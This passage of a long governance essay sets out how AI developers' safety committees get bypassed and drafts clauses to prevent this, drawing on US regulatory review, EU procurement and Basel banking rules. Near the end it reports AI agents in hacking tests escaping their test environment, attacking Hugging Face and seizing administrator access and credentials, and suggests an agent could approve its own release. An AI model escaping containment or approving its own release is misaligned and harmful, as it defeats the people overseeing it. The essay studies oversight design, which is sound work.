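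Suppose 40 small product trials miss a safety committee's review each year. One in 20 has a serious fault that a review would catch, so the company suffers two such faults a year, and each costs €200,000 to fix. The committee could ask for a brief notice of every trial and review only the riskiest, which would cost €60,000 and leave an average of half a fault a year. Or it could review every trial fully for €350,000, but teams would then disguise four trials a year as something else to avoid the delay, leaving an average of 0.2 faults a year.

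| Response | Cost of the response | Total cost if a fault costs €200,000 | Total cost if a fault costs €2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €400,000 | €4 million |
| Short notice, examine the riskiest | €60,000 | €160,000 | €1.06 million |
| Full review of every trial | €350,000 | €390,000 | €750,000 |

Short notice is clearly best when faults do little harm, and full review is then barely better than doing nothing. If faults do ten times as much harm, full review becomes the best option, even though some teams evade it. These results depend on the estimates used, and a committee will find it hard to quantify a rare disaster. The committee should also count the damage to its own authority if staff see that skipping review has no consequences. That damage is likely to be greater after a deliberate evasion than after an honest mistake, so motive can affect the choice of response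 even when the direct harm is the same.

People who avoided review also shouldn't use the test as an excuse. They may argue that the bypass did little harm, but the committee should decide whether to tolerate it, and should record the decision so that nobody mistakes it for permission next time.

Congress could abolish the thresholds that exempt smaller arms transfers from notice. Without them, it would have received about 120 more notices a month for Saudi Arabia and the UAE alone, most of them probably routine, leaving its committees less time for the large sales. A narrower rule could require notice of a small transfer only when Congress already has a hold on a larger transfer of similar items. This would cover the bomb components but exempt most of the other approvals. The department might respond by describing the components differently, so Congress would also need to check a sample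 of the transfers it wasn't told about.

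## Writing a remit that is hard to get round

Many of the bypasses described so far depended on a few words in the text that set up the oversight body. Whoever drafts that text faces eight main choices, and governments and financial regulators have already tried options for most of them.

The model clauses below are written for a safety committee at an AI developer whose management needs the committee's approval before acting. A lawyer would have to adapt them, and they will achieve little if breaking them has no consequences.

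### Define matters by their effect

A drafter can list the kinds of decision that need review, such as releases and contracts above €1 million, or describe the effects that make a decision important. A list is easy to apply, because a sales manager can see what a contract is worth without asking anyone. But people can avoid review by giving a decision a form that isn't on the list. A definition by effect covers forms that nobody has thought of yet, but it leads to more arguments about what counts.

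*Executive Order #12866* uses both methods. Besides the $100 million figure, it treats a rule as significant if it may materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment or public health, with no minimum amount. It also covers early steps, such as a notice of inquiry, if the agency expects them to lead to a rule.

The weak point of Executive Order 12866 is its definition of a "rule", which covers only text that the agency intends to have the force of law. An agency can avoid review by issuing guidance and claiming no such intention, however large the guidance's effect. This is why President George W. Bush needed a separate order to bring significant guidance into review.

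A committee can combine a general test with a list of examples:

> The committee reviews every decision, whatever it is called, that gives a new group of people access to a model, significantly increases what a model can do or the harm it could cause, or weakens its safeguards. Releases, previews, trials, partner access, contractor access and use by more than 100 employees always need review.

The examples help staff who have never thought about the committee's purpose, and the general test catches whatever the examples leave out.

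### Let the committee settle doubts about scope

Words such as "significantly" will cause disputes. If the decision-maker settles them, she can answer quickly and knows the project, but she is judging her own case. The board of directors would be more neutral and probably slower. The committee knows best what it needs to see, but it may be tempted to stretch its remit.

OIRA has this power over agencies' lists of planned actions, but if it does not respond within ten working days, an action the agency marked as not significant escapes review unless the plan later changes materially. Mendelson and Wiener cite a 2011 law review note that found OIRA had changed numerous rules from "not significant" to "significant" and only a few the other way. This suggests that agencies tend to understate the significance of their actions.

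It could also lead OIRA to overreach. Lisa Heinzerling, a former Environmental Protection Agency official, has claimed that OIRA regularly reviews rules the order doesn't clearly cover. A right of appeal limits this danger. Under the order, an agency head can take a dispute to the President, but a member of the public can't.

OIRA's rule on silence suits an office with full-time staff. In a committee that meets once a month, ten days of silence may mean only that nobody has opened the email. It is safer to reverse the rule:

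> Each month management sends the committee a list of planned decisions, including those it considers outside the remit. Anyone who is unsure whether a matter needs review must ask the committee, which answers in writing within five working days. Until it answers, the matter counts as needing review. Only the committee may decide that a matter falls outside its remit, but management may appeal to the board of directors.

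Under this clause, the legal advice that Sam Altman reportedly cited to Mira Murati could not have taken the model off the agenda, even if he had reported it accurately. The lawyers could have given the committee their view, but the committee would have decided.

The list should also go to people outside the committee. OIRA has to circulate each agency's annual plan to other affected agencies within ten days, so they can point out conflicts. In a company, the security team may recognise a project that the committee would not.

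### Add related matters together

A rule against splitting can depend on intention or on effect. A test of intention is fairer to someone who had an innocent reason for using several contracts, but a reviewer will rarely have the evidence to apply it.

The European Union's 2014 procurement directive, which obliges public bodies to follow set procedures for large purchases, uses tests of both intention and effect. A buyer may not choose a method of valuing a purchase with the intention of avoiding the directive. Nor may it divide a purchase with the effect of avoiding it, unless it has objective reasons. The effect test does not require proof of intention, and the exception for objective reasons gives an innocent buyer a defence.

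The directive also specifies how to add up the value of purchases. In the version of January 2024, the threshold for most supplies and services that local authorities buy was €221,000, an amount the European Commission revises every two years. Lots count together, so a town that buys €300,000 of services in three lots of €100,000 must follow the directive for each lot. The estimate includes options and renewals. For regular purchases, it covers a year of contracts, and a service contract with no fixed end or total price counts as 48 monthly payments. Such a service at €5,000 a month therefore counts as €240,000 and exceeds the threshold.

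The town may leave out service lots below €80,000 if together they make up no more than 20% of the whole purchase. A more worrying exception allows a unit to value its contracts separately if it is independently responsible for its own purchasing. A company could easily create such units, so a committee should add matters up across the whole organisation.

A contract can also grow after approval. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) generally requires a new procedure for a substantial change. A change is substantial if, for example, the new terms would have attracted other bidders or let a different bid win, or considerably extend the contract's scope. Small changes need no new procedure as long as their combined value stays below the directive's threshold and below 10% of the original contract's value, or 15% for building works.

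The directive is less strict about necessary extra work and unforeseen circumstances. Each such change may separately add as much as 50% of the original price. A €1 million contract could grow by €500,000 twice and reach €2 million, if the buyer met the other conditions, published a notice each time and was not trying to get round the directive. A committee would do better to count all increases together.

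Decisions can also avoid oversight when work is added to a finished contract. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Public contract modifications* (2026) describes an EU Court of Justice case about work that a public body added after the original job was complete but before it had paid. According to the law firm, the court clarified that a contract ends on completion. A committee should likewise treat new work under an old approval as a new matter.

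These rules may change. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive, and the EU institutions hope to finish negotiating it by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). Mondaq's *The Commission’s EU Public Procurement Act Proposal* (2026) notes that the proposal also covers how contracts are valued and modified.

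A committee's version could be much shorter:

> Decisions made within 12 months of each other count as one matter if they serve the same purpose or concern the same model, unless management shows that they arose independently. If their expected total, including options and renewals, reaches the threshold, every part needs review. An approved matter needs a new review if a change might have altered the committee's decision, or if changes since approval add up to more than 10% of the approved value or number of users.

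Suppose the threshold is 500 users and the sales department signs 40 access agreements for 50 people each. If the department planned all 40 from the start, the first agreement needs review. Otherwise, the tenth needs review because it brings the total to 500.

### Remove the gain from relabelling

A remit can forbid people to relabel a matter, require approval for a new label, or allow the new label but remove any advantage it brings. A ban is too strict, because projects change. Approval works if the committee can tell a good reason from a bad one, while removing the advantage doesn't require it to judge reasons at all.

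Bank regulators have used this approach because banks can save money by relabelling assets. A bank assigns each asset to one of two "books". The trading book is for assets the bank means to resell soon or use to profit from short-term price movements, and the banking book is for most others, such as loans to small businesses. Each book has its own rules for how much capital the bank must have to absorb losses, so moving an asset between books may reduce the amount required.

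*Boundary between the banking book and the trading book*, an international standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, requires a bank that moves an asset between the two books to calculate its total capital requirement immediately before and after the move. If the requirement falls, the bank faces a surcharge equal to the difference, which it must publicly disclose. For example, if a move cuts the requirement from €100 million to €94 million, the surcharge is €6 million, so the bank must still hold €100 million. The surcharge shrinks to zero as the assets mature.

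The bank also needs its supervisor's approval in advance, and can't normally reverse the move. A sale from one book to the other counts as a move even at a fair market price, so a bank can't present the transfer as ordinary trading.

A surcharge on moving assets between books doesn't address assets that a bank put in the wrong book from the start. The standard therefore lists assets that must go in each book, and others that go in the trading book by default. A bank that wants to put one of these default assets in the other book has to give its supervisor evidence and get explicit approval. The supervisor can also reassign many other assets if the bank can't justify its choice.

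These rules can be hard on an honest bank, which must normally meet the surcharge as well as the continuing requirements of the new book. Nobody recalculates the surcharge if conditions change. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants the boundary to reduce the incentive to exploit the difference between the books, and it left out recalculation to keep the rule simple to operate.

The rules have also proved hard to introduce. The EU has written its own version into law, but the European Banking Authority (2026) advised on 3 August that supervisors should not prioritise enforcing it until the end of 2029, or until new legislation takes effect if that is sooner. This advice applies only if a further EU measure, which the European Parliament and the Council were then scrutinising, enters into force. The authority thought that running two sets of boundary rules side by side would be complex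 and costly, and that it was reasonable to see first how other countries applied theirs. The Basel rules are a good model for a clause, but Europe has little experience yet of how well they work.

A safety committee can take away the advantage without calculating a surcharge:

> A matter keeps the same review and safeguards if its name, category or responsible team changes. The committee may reduce them if management shows that the risk itself has fallen.

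If a team renames a "release" as a "preview" after learning that releases need approval, the preview needs approval too. A team that has really cut a launch from 5,000 users to five can ask for a lighter review.

### Impose a standstill

Without a standstill, a committee may learn of a decision only when cancelling it would cost more than letting it run. It is harder to decide what should happen if the committee is slow. A standstill that lasts until the committee answers lets it block a project by doing nothing, while one that ends automatically lets management get its way by submitting a confusing file and waiting.

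OIRA's standstill ends automatically after 90 days, but the count starts only when the agency has submitted the draft and the required analysis. The limit is ten working days for preliminary steps, and 45 days for material that OIRA has already reviewed if nothing important has changed. The budget director can extend the period once, by up to 30 days. The agency's head can also request an extension, and the order sets no limit on its length. An agency that needs OIRA's goodwill may feel pressure to request one.

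An agency that wants to publish sooner can appeal to the President, whose advisers have 60 days to make recommendations. A company could use an appeal as the answer to delay in general, so that a slow committee loses control of the timetable but its silence never counts as approval:

> Until the committee approves a matter, nobody may start the work, give access, announce the decision or sign a contract for it, unless the contract takes effect only once the committee approves. The committee decides within 20 working days of receiving complete papers. If it misses this deadline, management may ask the board of directors to decide.

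The committee should publish a list of the documents that make up "complete papers". Otherwise it could keep asking for one more document and the 20 days would never begin.

### Allow for emergencies

If a remit has no exception for emergencies, managers will break it when a real emergency comes, and afterwards they may take the rest of it less seriously. An exception without limits is no better, since people can then describe any deadline as an emergency.

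The emergency exception in *Executive Order #12866* requires prompt notice, but it doesn't define an emergency or set a date on which an emergency rule lapses. The EU's procurement directive has a more useful test in its provisions on contract changes, where one of the exceptions covers only circumstances that a diligent buyer could not have foreseen. A committee can borrow that test and add an expiry date:

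> If delay would cause serious harm that a careful manager could not have foreseen in time, the chief executive may act before the review, but only as far as the emergency requires. Lost revenue alone is not serious harm. The chief executive must tell the committee the same day. The permission ends after 14 days unless the committee extends it, and the committee reviews both the decision and the claim of urgency within 30 days. An irreversible step needs the consent of two committee members.

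The last sentence is necessary because an expiry date works only for things that someone can stop. A company can withdraw employees' access to a model after 14 days, but it can't recall a model that outsiders have already downloaded. At least two members must therefore be reachable at short notice, including at weekends, which is a burden on a part-time committee.

Under this clause, Mike Pompeo would have had to tell the people whose review he wanted to skip why his department could not have foreseen in April the threat he cited in May. He might have had an answer, since the danger may have grown in between.

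### Make the remit follow the work

A remit that names particular units makes clear who is covered, but a reorganisation can make it obsolete, as happened to the memorandum of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. A remit that names functions, such as "testing models on members of the public", still applies when another team takes over the work. But it can overlap with other committees' remits, so two bodies may review the same matter.

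US practice has moved towards wider coverage. While independent agencies were exempt from OIRA review, the 1993 order still required them to list their planned rules in the government's published agenda, so OIRA could see work that had moved outside its review. After President Trump brought these agencies under review in 2025, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) addressed OIRA's instructions to certain agencies and commissions as well as to the executive departments.

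Partners are more difficult than departments because a company's internal rules don't bind them. The company has to put the duty into the contract and keep some way of enforcing it:

> The remit still applies to work that another team, subsidiary, contractor or partner takes over. The company may give another organisation a copy of a model only under a contract that binds that organisation to these rules and lets the company end the organisation's use of the model if it breaks them. If another body reviews the same matter, the committee may rely on its findings after seeing the evidence.

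A powerful partner may refuse such terms, as Microsoft might well have done when it was supplying OpenAI's computing power. The committee would then at least know before anyone signed that it was about to lose control of one copy of the model.

### Require consent to changes in the remit

All of these clauses are useless if management can delete them the day before they apply. The strictest protection is to require the committee's consent for every change. This could entrench a bad committee, which might refuse to merge with a better one or to give up work it no longer does well. It also doesn't help a committee that wants a wider remit if the other side must consent too, which was part of the British committee's difficulty.

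OIRA has no such protection, and successive presidents have widened and narrowed its remit by order. This is reasonable for an office that works for the President, but a chief executive should not be able to change the remit of a committee that checks him. A middle course is to allow changes but require notice of them. Under the Basel standard, banks must update their policies on moving assets at least once a year and send the supervisor a copy with the changes highlighted.

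It seems best to require consent only for changes that weaken the committee, and to let the board of directors overrule a refusal openly and after a delay:

> A change that narrows the committee's remit, powers or access to information, or lowers the standards it applies, needs the committee's consent. If the committee refuses, the board of directors may overrule it by a published vote. The change then takes effect after 90 days and does not apply to matters already under way. A contract that would limit the committee's powers counts as such a change.

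The delay matters most when management already has a particular decision in mind. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model it applied that standard to. With a 90-day delay, the model would have had to meet the old standard or wait. The final sentence covers side agreements, which can remove a power without changing the committee's charter.

### The cost of a broad remit

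A broad clause brings more matters to the committee but doesn't give it more time to review them. If its members have 240 hours a year between them, they can spend six hours on each of 40 matters. If a lower threshold brings in 120 matters, they have two hours for each.

This can make the committee worse at its job. Suppose ten of the 120 matters contain a serious fault, eight of them among the 40 largest. A six-hour review finds a fault 90% of the time and a two-hour review finds it 50% of the time. The committee finds an average of 7.2 faults a year with the high threshold, but only five with the low threshold, even though it then reviews every matter.

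Requiring a short notice for every matter, then fully reviewing a few, avoids most of this loss. If reading a notice takes 15 minutes, 120 notices take 30 hours. The remaining 210 hours are enough for 35 full reviews, only five fewer than under the high threshold. The result depends on how well the committee chooses which 35 matters to review.

| Approach | Reviews | Faults found in an average year |
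|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 40 matters, six hours each | 7.2 |
| Low threshold | 120 matters, two hours each | 5.0 |
| Notice for all; the committee picks nine of the ten faulty matters | 35 matters, six hours each | 8.1 |
| Notice for all; the committee picks at random | 35 matters, six hours each | 2.6 |

To match the high threshold, the committee has to pick at least eight of the ten faulty matters. It can do so only if the notices are informative and honest. If the notices contain no useful information, the committee would do much better to spend two hours on every matter.

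OIRA similarly receives a list of all planned actions and fuller papers only for the significant ones. Each entry in the government's published agenda must include a summary, the legal authority, any legal deadline, and the name and telephone number of an official who knows the subject. A safety committee could ask for half a page on each decision, covering what it does, who gains access, when it takes effect, which earlier decisions it relates to, and whom to call.

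The committee should reserve perhaps five of its 35 full reviews for matters it picks at random. Managers have less reason to make a matter sound routine in their notice if they know it might get a full review anyway. If a notice turns out to be misleading, the committee also has reason to doubt that team's other notices.

### The clauses applied to earlier cases

The table applies the model clauses to cases from earlier sections, adapting them where the reviewer was not a company committee. It assumes the clauses were in force and binding and, for the disputed cases, that the reported facts are right. Judgements about what would have happened are partly guesswork.

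The clauses would have helped most where someone relied on a gap or a doubtful reading. They would have done little for the D.C. Council, which already had a clear threshold and a rule requiring prior approval, because the school system didn't follow either. Better drafting also can't stop someone from giving the directors a false report.

| Case | Clause most likely to have caught it | How it could still have slipped through |
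|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features that directors reportedly heard were approved | None | The directors would still have needed to ask for the approval document |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Following the work to partners; definition by effect, since a small public trial counts | Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could have ignored the contract |
| The claim that a GPT-4 model needed no DSB review | The committee settles scope | Management could have left the model off its monthly list |
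| GPT-4.1, released without a system card | Definition by effect, which doesn't depend on the word "frontier" | The clause ensures an internal review but not a public report |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms without filters | Definition by effect, which includes contractor access | The notice might not have mentioned that the filters were off |
| Anthropic's late change to its security standard | Consent to changes | The board could have overruled a refusal and delayed the model |
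| Microsoft's reported veto over OpenAI mergers | Consent to changes, which covers contracts | The clause protects a committee's powers, and OpenAI's merger pledge may not have belonged to any committee |
| Boeing's description of MCAS | Definition by effect | Boeing could have understated what the software could do |
| The Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine talks | None | The terms were not yet binding when the steering board saw them, so a standstill on signing came too late |
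| Kostal's pay offers | Standstill; adding the individual offers together | Kostal already had a standstill with the union, but it was binding "in honour" only |
| D.C. school contracts | None | Staff did not follow the existing rule |
| Aon's contract in D.C. | The committee settles scope; adding increases together | The payments did not appear in the city's tracking system |
| Emergency arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Limits on emergencies | Pompeo could have argued that the threat grew suddenly in May |
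| Small transfers of bomb components | Adding related matters together | The department could have argued that the orders arose independently |
| Britain's unit for screening takeovers | Following the work | Ministers could have argued that the work was economic policy, not security |

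## Making the remit binding on an AI developer

A committee's charter may require its approval for every contract that gives outsiders a new model, but an employee can still sign one without asking. If a dispute over the contract goes to court in the United States, Britain or another common-law country, the company often bears the consequences rather than its partner, even though the employee broke company rules.

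### When an unapproved contract still binds the company

Suppose an AI developer's head of sales signs a one-year contract that gives a software firm access to an unreleased model. She didn't ask for the safety committee's approval, which the developer's rules required. She had no *actual authority* to sign, because the developer had never allowed her to do so alone. But she may have had *apparent authority*, which exists when a company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone can act for it. The developer gave her the title, let her negotiate for three months and honoured the last ten contracts she signed. If the software firm had no reason to ask about a committee, a court would probably hold the developer to the contract.

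The belief has to come from something the company did. A junior engineer can't acquire apparent authority by telling a customer that he has it. The outsider also loses its protection if it knew approval was missing, or if the deal was so odd that a sensible buyer would have checked. Microsoft, for example, could hardly have claimed ignorance of the DSB, which it helped to run. Britain's Companies Act 2006 also generally lets someone who deals with a company in good faith rely on the directors' power to bind it, even if the company's constitution limits that power.

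These rules weaken committees, but the alternative would be worse for everyone else. Customers would have to study a supplier's internal rules before buying anything, and a company could escape a bad deal by pointing out that it hadn't consulted its own committee. The company can still discipline the head of sales, but that won't end the partner's access.

Delay can weaken the company's position. If it learns about the contract in June and keeps accepting the monthly payments, a court may find that it has *ratified* the contract, or adopted it after the fact. A committee that discovers an unapproved contract should therefore ask the company's lawyers to object before the next payment arrives.

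Decisions inside the company are easier to reverse, because no outsider has relied on them. If a team gives 300 researchers a model without approval, the company can withdraw it the same afternoon.

### Telling partners and making approval a condition

The simplest protection is to tell partners about the limit. A developer can state on its order forms, and at the start of every negotiation, that nobody may grant access to an unreleased model without the committee's written approval. A partner who has read this can't easily claim they thought the head of sales could decide alone. But if the developer repeatedly honours contracts the committee didn't approve, partners may reasonably conclude that the limit is a formality.

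It is safer to make approval a condition of the contract, so that the partner gets no right to the model until the committee agrees:

> This agreement gives no right to use any model until the company delivers the safety committee's written approval, identified by number and date. Only the committee may give or waive this approval. Early access, payment or the passage of time does not replace it. If the committee has not given its approval within 60 days, either party may withdraw without cost.

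The second sentence is there because a company can usually waive a condition that exists for its own benefit. Without that sentence, the head of sales might waive the requirement for the committee's approval in an email. The wording may still fail, since courts sometimes find that the parties' later conduct overrode what they wrote.

The last sentence keeps the decision open. In the first section's invented example, the committee let a harmful contract run because cancelling it was too expensive. With this clause, refusing would have cost nothing. The partner takes on more risk because it may plan a product around a model it never gets, and it may ask for a lower price or a quick answer in return. Partners will accept the clause much more readily if the committee reliably answers within 20 working days.

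### Tying access to a recorded approval

A computer system can refuse access automatically, without relying on anyone to read a contract clause. When the committee approves a matter, its secretary would enter the model version, the permitted users and an expiry date in a register. The system that creates accounts and releases models would check the register before doing either. If the committee approved 50 users at one firm until 30 June, the system would refuse a 51st account, any account at a second firm, and all access from 1 July.

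Engineers can link an approval to one exact version of a model with a *hash*, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. With such a system, whoever prepared the release of the model Mira Murati asked about would have needed an approval number, which Sam Altman's reported remark about the legal department would not have supplied.

Correcting a small bug changes the hash just as retraining the whole model does, so the committee would have to approve some classes of minor update in advance. Otherwise engineers will ask for a general override and use it for everything. Some override is necessary for emergencies, but the system should report each use to the committee immediately. The people who run the release system also shouldn't be able to edit the register.

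The models themselves may be able to defeat these controls. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. An agent with that access might be able to approve its own release. A developer should therefore keep the register and its keys on a system that models under test can't reach.

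Access controls also do little about copies, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but has only the contract to restrain a partner that has its own copy.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The nonprofit that founded OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company called OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

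In a memorandum of understanding, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. They give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a remit that OpenAI can't quietly change on its own.

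The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety and security practices at the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates with respect to model development and deployment". It can require precautions, including a halt to a release, even if the model has passed the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The memorandum also required a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

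On these issues, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If a safety review would delay a launch and cost shareholders $500 million, the directors must ignore the shareholders' loss. The rule is strict as written, but a director could argue that the lost money would have paid for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would benefit from the delay. Both arguments are about the mission, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when a director's real motive is profit.

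The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the PBC. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC's shares and will get more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this could bias the SSC towards faster releases. A charity can spend such gains on its mission, which makes the conflict less serious than a private investor's but doesn't remove it.

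The best evidence that the SSC's powers are real is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

### What the SSC might never see

The memorandum doesn't require the PBC to bring a matter to the SSC when a particular event occurs, such as the first internal use of a model. The contract between the PBC and the nonprofit or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the SSC's authority may contain such a requirement, but neither document is public. OpenAI also hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval.

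Kolter's right to information depends partly on what management tells the PBC's directors. As chair, he can attend all their meetings, and he receives the information they regularly get, plus anything else they are sent about safety and security. He learns nothing this way if management doesn't inform the directors. A right to attend meetings would not have helped the earlier directors learn of the Indian test, because Altman reportedly never told them about it.

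The Hugging Face attack raises a harder question about scope, because it came from a test rather than a release. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack followed within a week.

The SSC oversees model development, so the decision to resume was the kind it exists to review. It is less clear whether the PBC needed the SSC's approval. The memorandum mentions halting releases as the strongest measure the SSC can require. It seems better to read this as covering tests too, since a committee that can stop a release should also be able to require a safer test, but it could be read narrowly to mean that the SSC can't halt a test. The private contract could settle the point either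 way.

It is also unknown whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. If the contract required approval and nobody sought it, the tests bypassed the committee. If the contract requires approval only for releases, the committee's remit has a serious gap. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation into the attack, which is useful but comes after the attack took place.

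The memorandum doesn't specify what happens if an action that needed the SSC's approval goes ahead without it. The nonprofit could presumably sue the PBC for breaking their contract, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, who would have to authorise the lawsuit, also sit on the PBC's board. A partner that signed an unapproved deal with the PBC might be able to keep it, because the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is private. But the memorandum is public, so a large partner with good lawyers would find it harder to claim that it didn't know approval was needed.

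The attorneys general have limited notice of changes. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how long before. It requires 21 days' notice for four other kinds of change, such as a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. A day's notice might satisfy the wording for the SSC but would leave little time to object. The memorandum also provides for prompt delivery of the contract behind the approval right and of any material amendments, but the amendments could arrive after they take effect.

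These are still stronger protections than an ordinary company committee has. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about it.

### Whether OpenAI met the one-year deadlines

OpenAI had one year from the restructuring to have a second director, besides the SSC's chair, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It met this deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, would join its board and the SSC. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which the rule allows because an observer isn't a director.

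*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, dates the appointment to 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. It calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was timed for public relations. The timing may well reflect the uproar over Hugging Face, but Christiano is a serious choice. The two directors could not outvote the other nine on the full board. They have more influence in the SSC, but every other nonprofit director also sits on the PBC's board, so any other SSC members must too.

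The second annual duty is to publish a report on the PBC's progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so its deadline is debatable. Directors who sit on both boards must also have yearly training on their duties to each, and there was no public confirmation that they had received it.

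Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. This presumption is fair to OpenAI but gives readers little evidence of compliance, because a missed approval would usually leave no public trace.

One of the three commitments the coalition considered potentially breached was the duty to consider only the mission on safety. It thought the Hugging Face attack called the directors' compliance into question. The attack is weak evidence of what the directors considered, because people with the right aim can still allow an attack through poor judgement. Another was the duty to have a majority of independent directors, which the coalition doubted was met because several directors have business ties to OpenAI. A breach of this duty is hard to establish because the memorandum lets the PBC's board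 judge its directors' independence.

The third complaint concerned resources. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, even though the SSC's members are part-time. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the PBC and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board has the final word, so it could demand staff for the SSC if they are lacking.

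OpenAI has given only partial answers in public. Christiano's appointment resolved the coalition's complaint that there was no second director. The Foundation's announcement describes the SSC as governing safety and security "across all of OpenAI". That wording supports a broad remit, but the announcement doesn't disclose the contract. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so the remark may mean less than critics think. It is still an odd way to describe a body that can halt the PBC's releases.

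### Whether the SSC could stop a partner's test

The phrase "controlled affiliates" covers the PBC and the companies under it. The memorandum doesn't define "controlled", but in company law the word usually refers to the power to direct another company's management, often through a majority of the votes. The phrase doesn't cover an independent partner, however closely it works with OpenAI. If Microsoft repeated its Indian test today with a copy it already had, the SSC could not rely on this phrase to order Microsoft to stop.

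The SSC's approval right covers the PBC's actions on safety, so it still covers OpenAI's own part in such a test, such as handing over a copy, agreeing to a trial or leaving a partner's access switched on. Reading "deployment" to include any use of an OpenAI model, whoever runs it, would stretch the sentence, which concerns the practices of OpenAI and its affiliates. The most difficult case would be a joint venture in which OpenAI held exactly half the votes.

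The gap matters more than it did in 2022 because, according to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The SSC should therefore insist on reviewing any contract that gives a partner a copy of a model, because that review may be its last chance to set conditions for the copy.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board rather than over individual models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said they would hold a special class of shares with the right to elect and remove some directors, and that the number of these directors would rise in stages to a majority of the board.

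The Trust can therefore replace directors who tolerate bypasses, but this power does not let it stop a particular release. If Anthropic's management gave a partner a dangerous model without the required review, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or elect new ones. If OpenAI's management did the same, its SSC could order a halt the next day, provided it had heard about the decision. The Trust's only direct power of approval covers certain Risk Reports.

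According to the 2023 description, Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A quiet trial with one customer would probably not require notice. The company's scaling policy has added narrower duties. Under its 2025 versions, before deploying a model under the policy's safeguards, management had to share its decision with the board and the Trust. The board also had to consult the Trust before changing the policy, which gave the trustees time to object but no veto.

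Amendments to the Trust ordinarily need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without it. Anthropic presented this exception as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. That is a reasonable precaution for an untested structure, but investors who dislike the Trust's decisions could also use it to remove the Trust's powers if enough of them agreed. With OpenAI's SSC, an outside party, the attorney general, must at least be told about such a change in advance.

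Publicity gives the trustees some additional influence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the Trust. A trustee who learned of a bypass could describe it in such a commentary, though months later.

### What the laws cover

A company can't amend a statute the way it can amend its own charter or, if its partners agree, its terms with them. But the recent laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) still let the developer decide much of the scope.

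| Rule | Who defines the scope | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The law lists topics; the developer writes its own framework | A state emergency office receives summaries and incident reports; some employees have protection if they report | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
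| EU code for general-purpose models | The code lists topics; the developer writes its own framework | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | The companies and the White House agreed the text | "Independent auditors" | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI and each assessor | The four assessors, within agreed limits | Mainly publicity |

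California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly covers a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must follow its published framework, so skipping a review that the framework promises could break the law.

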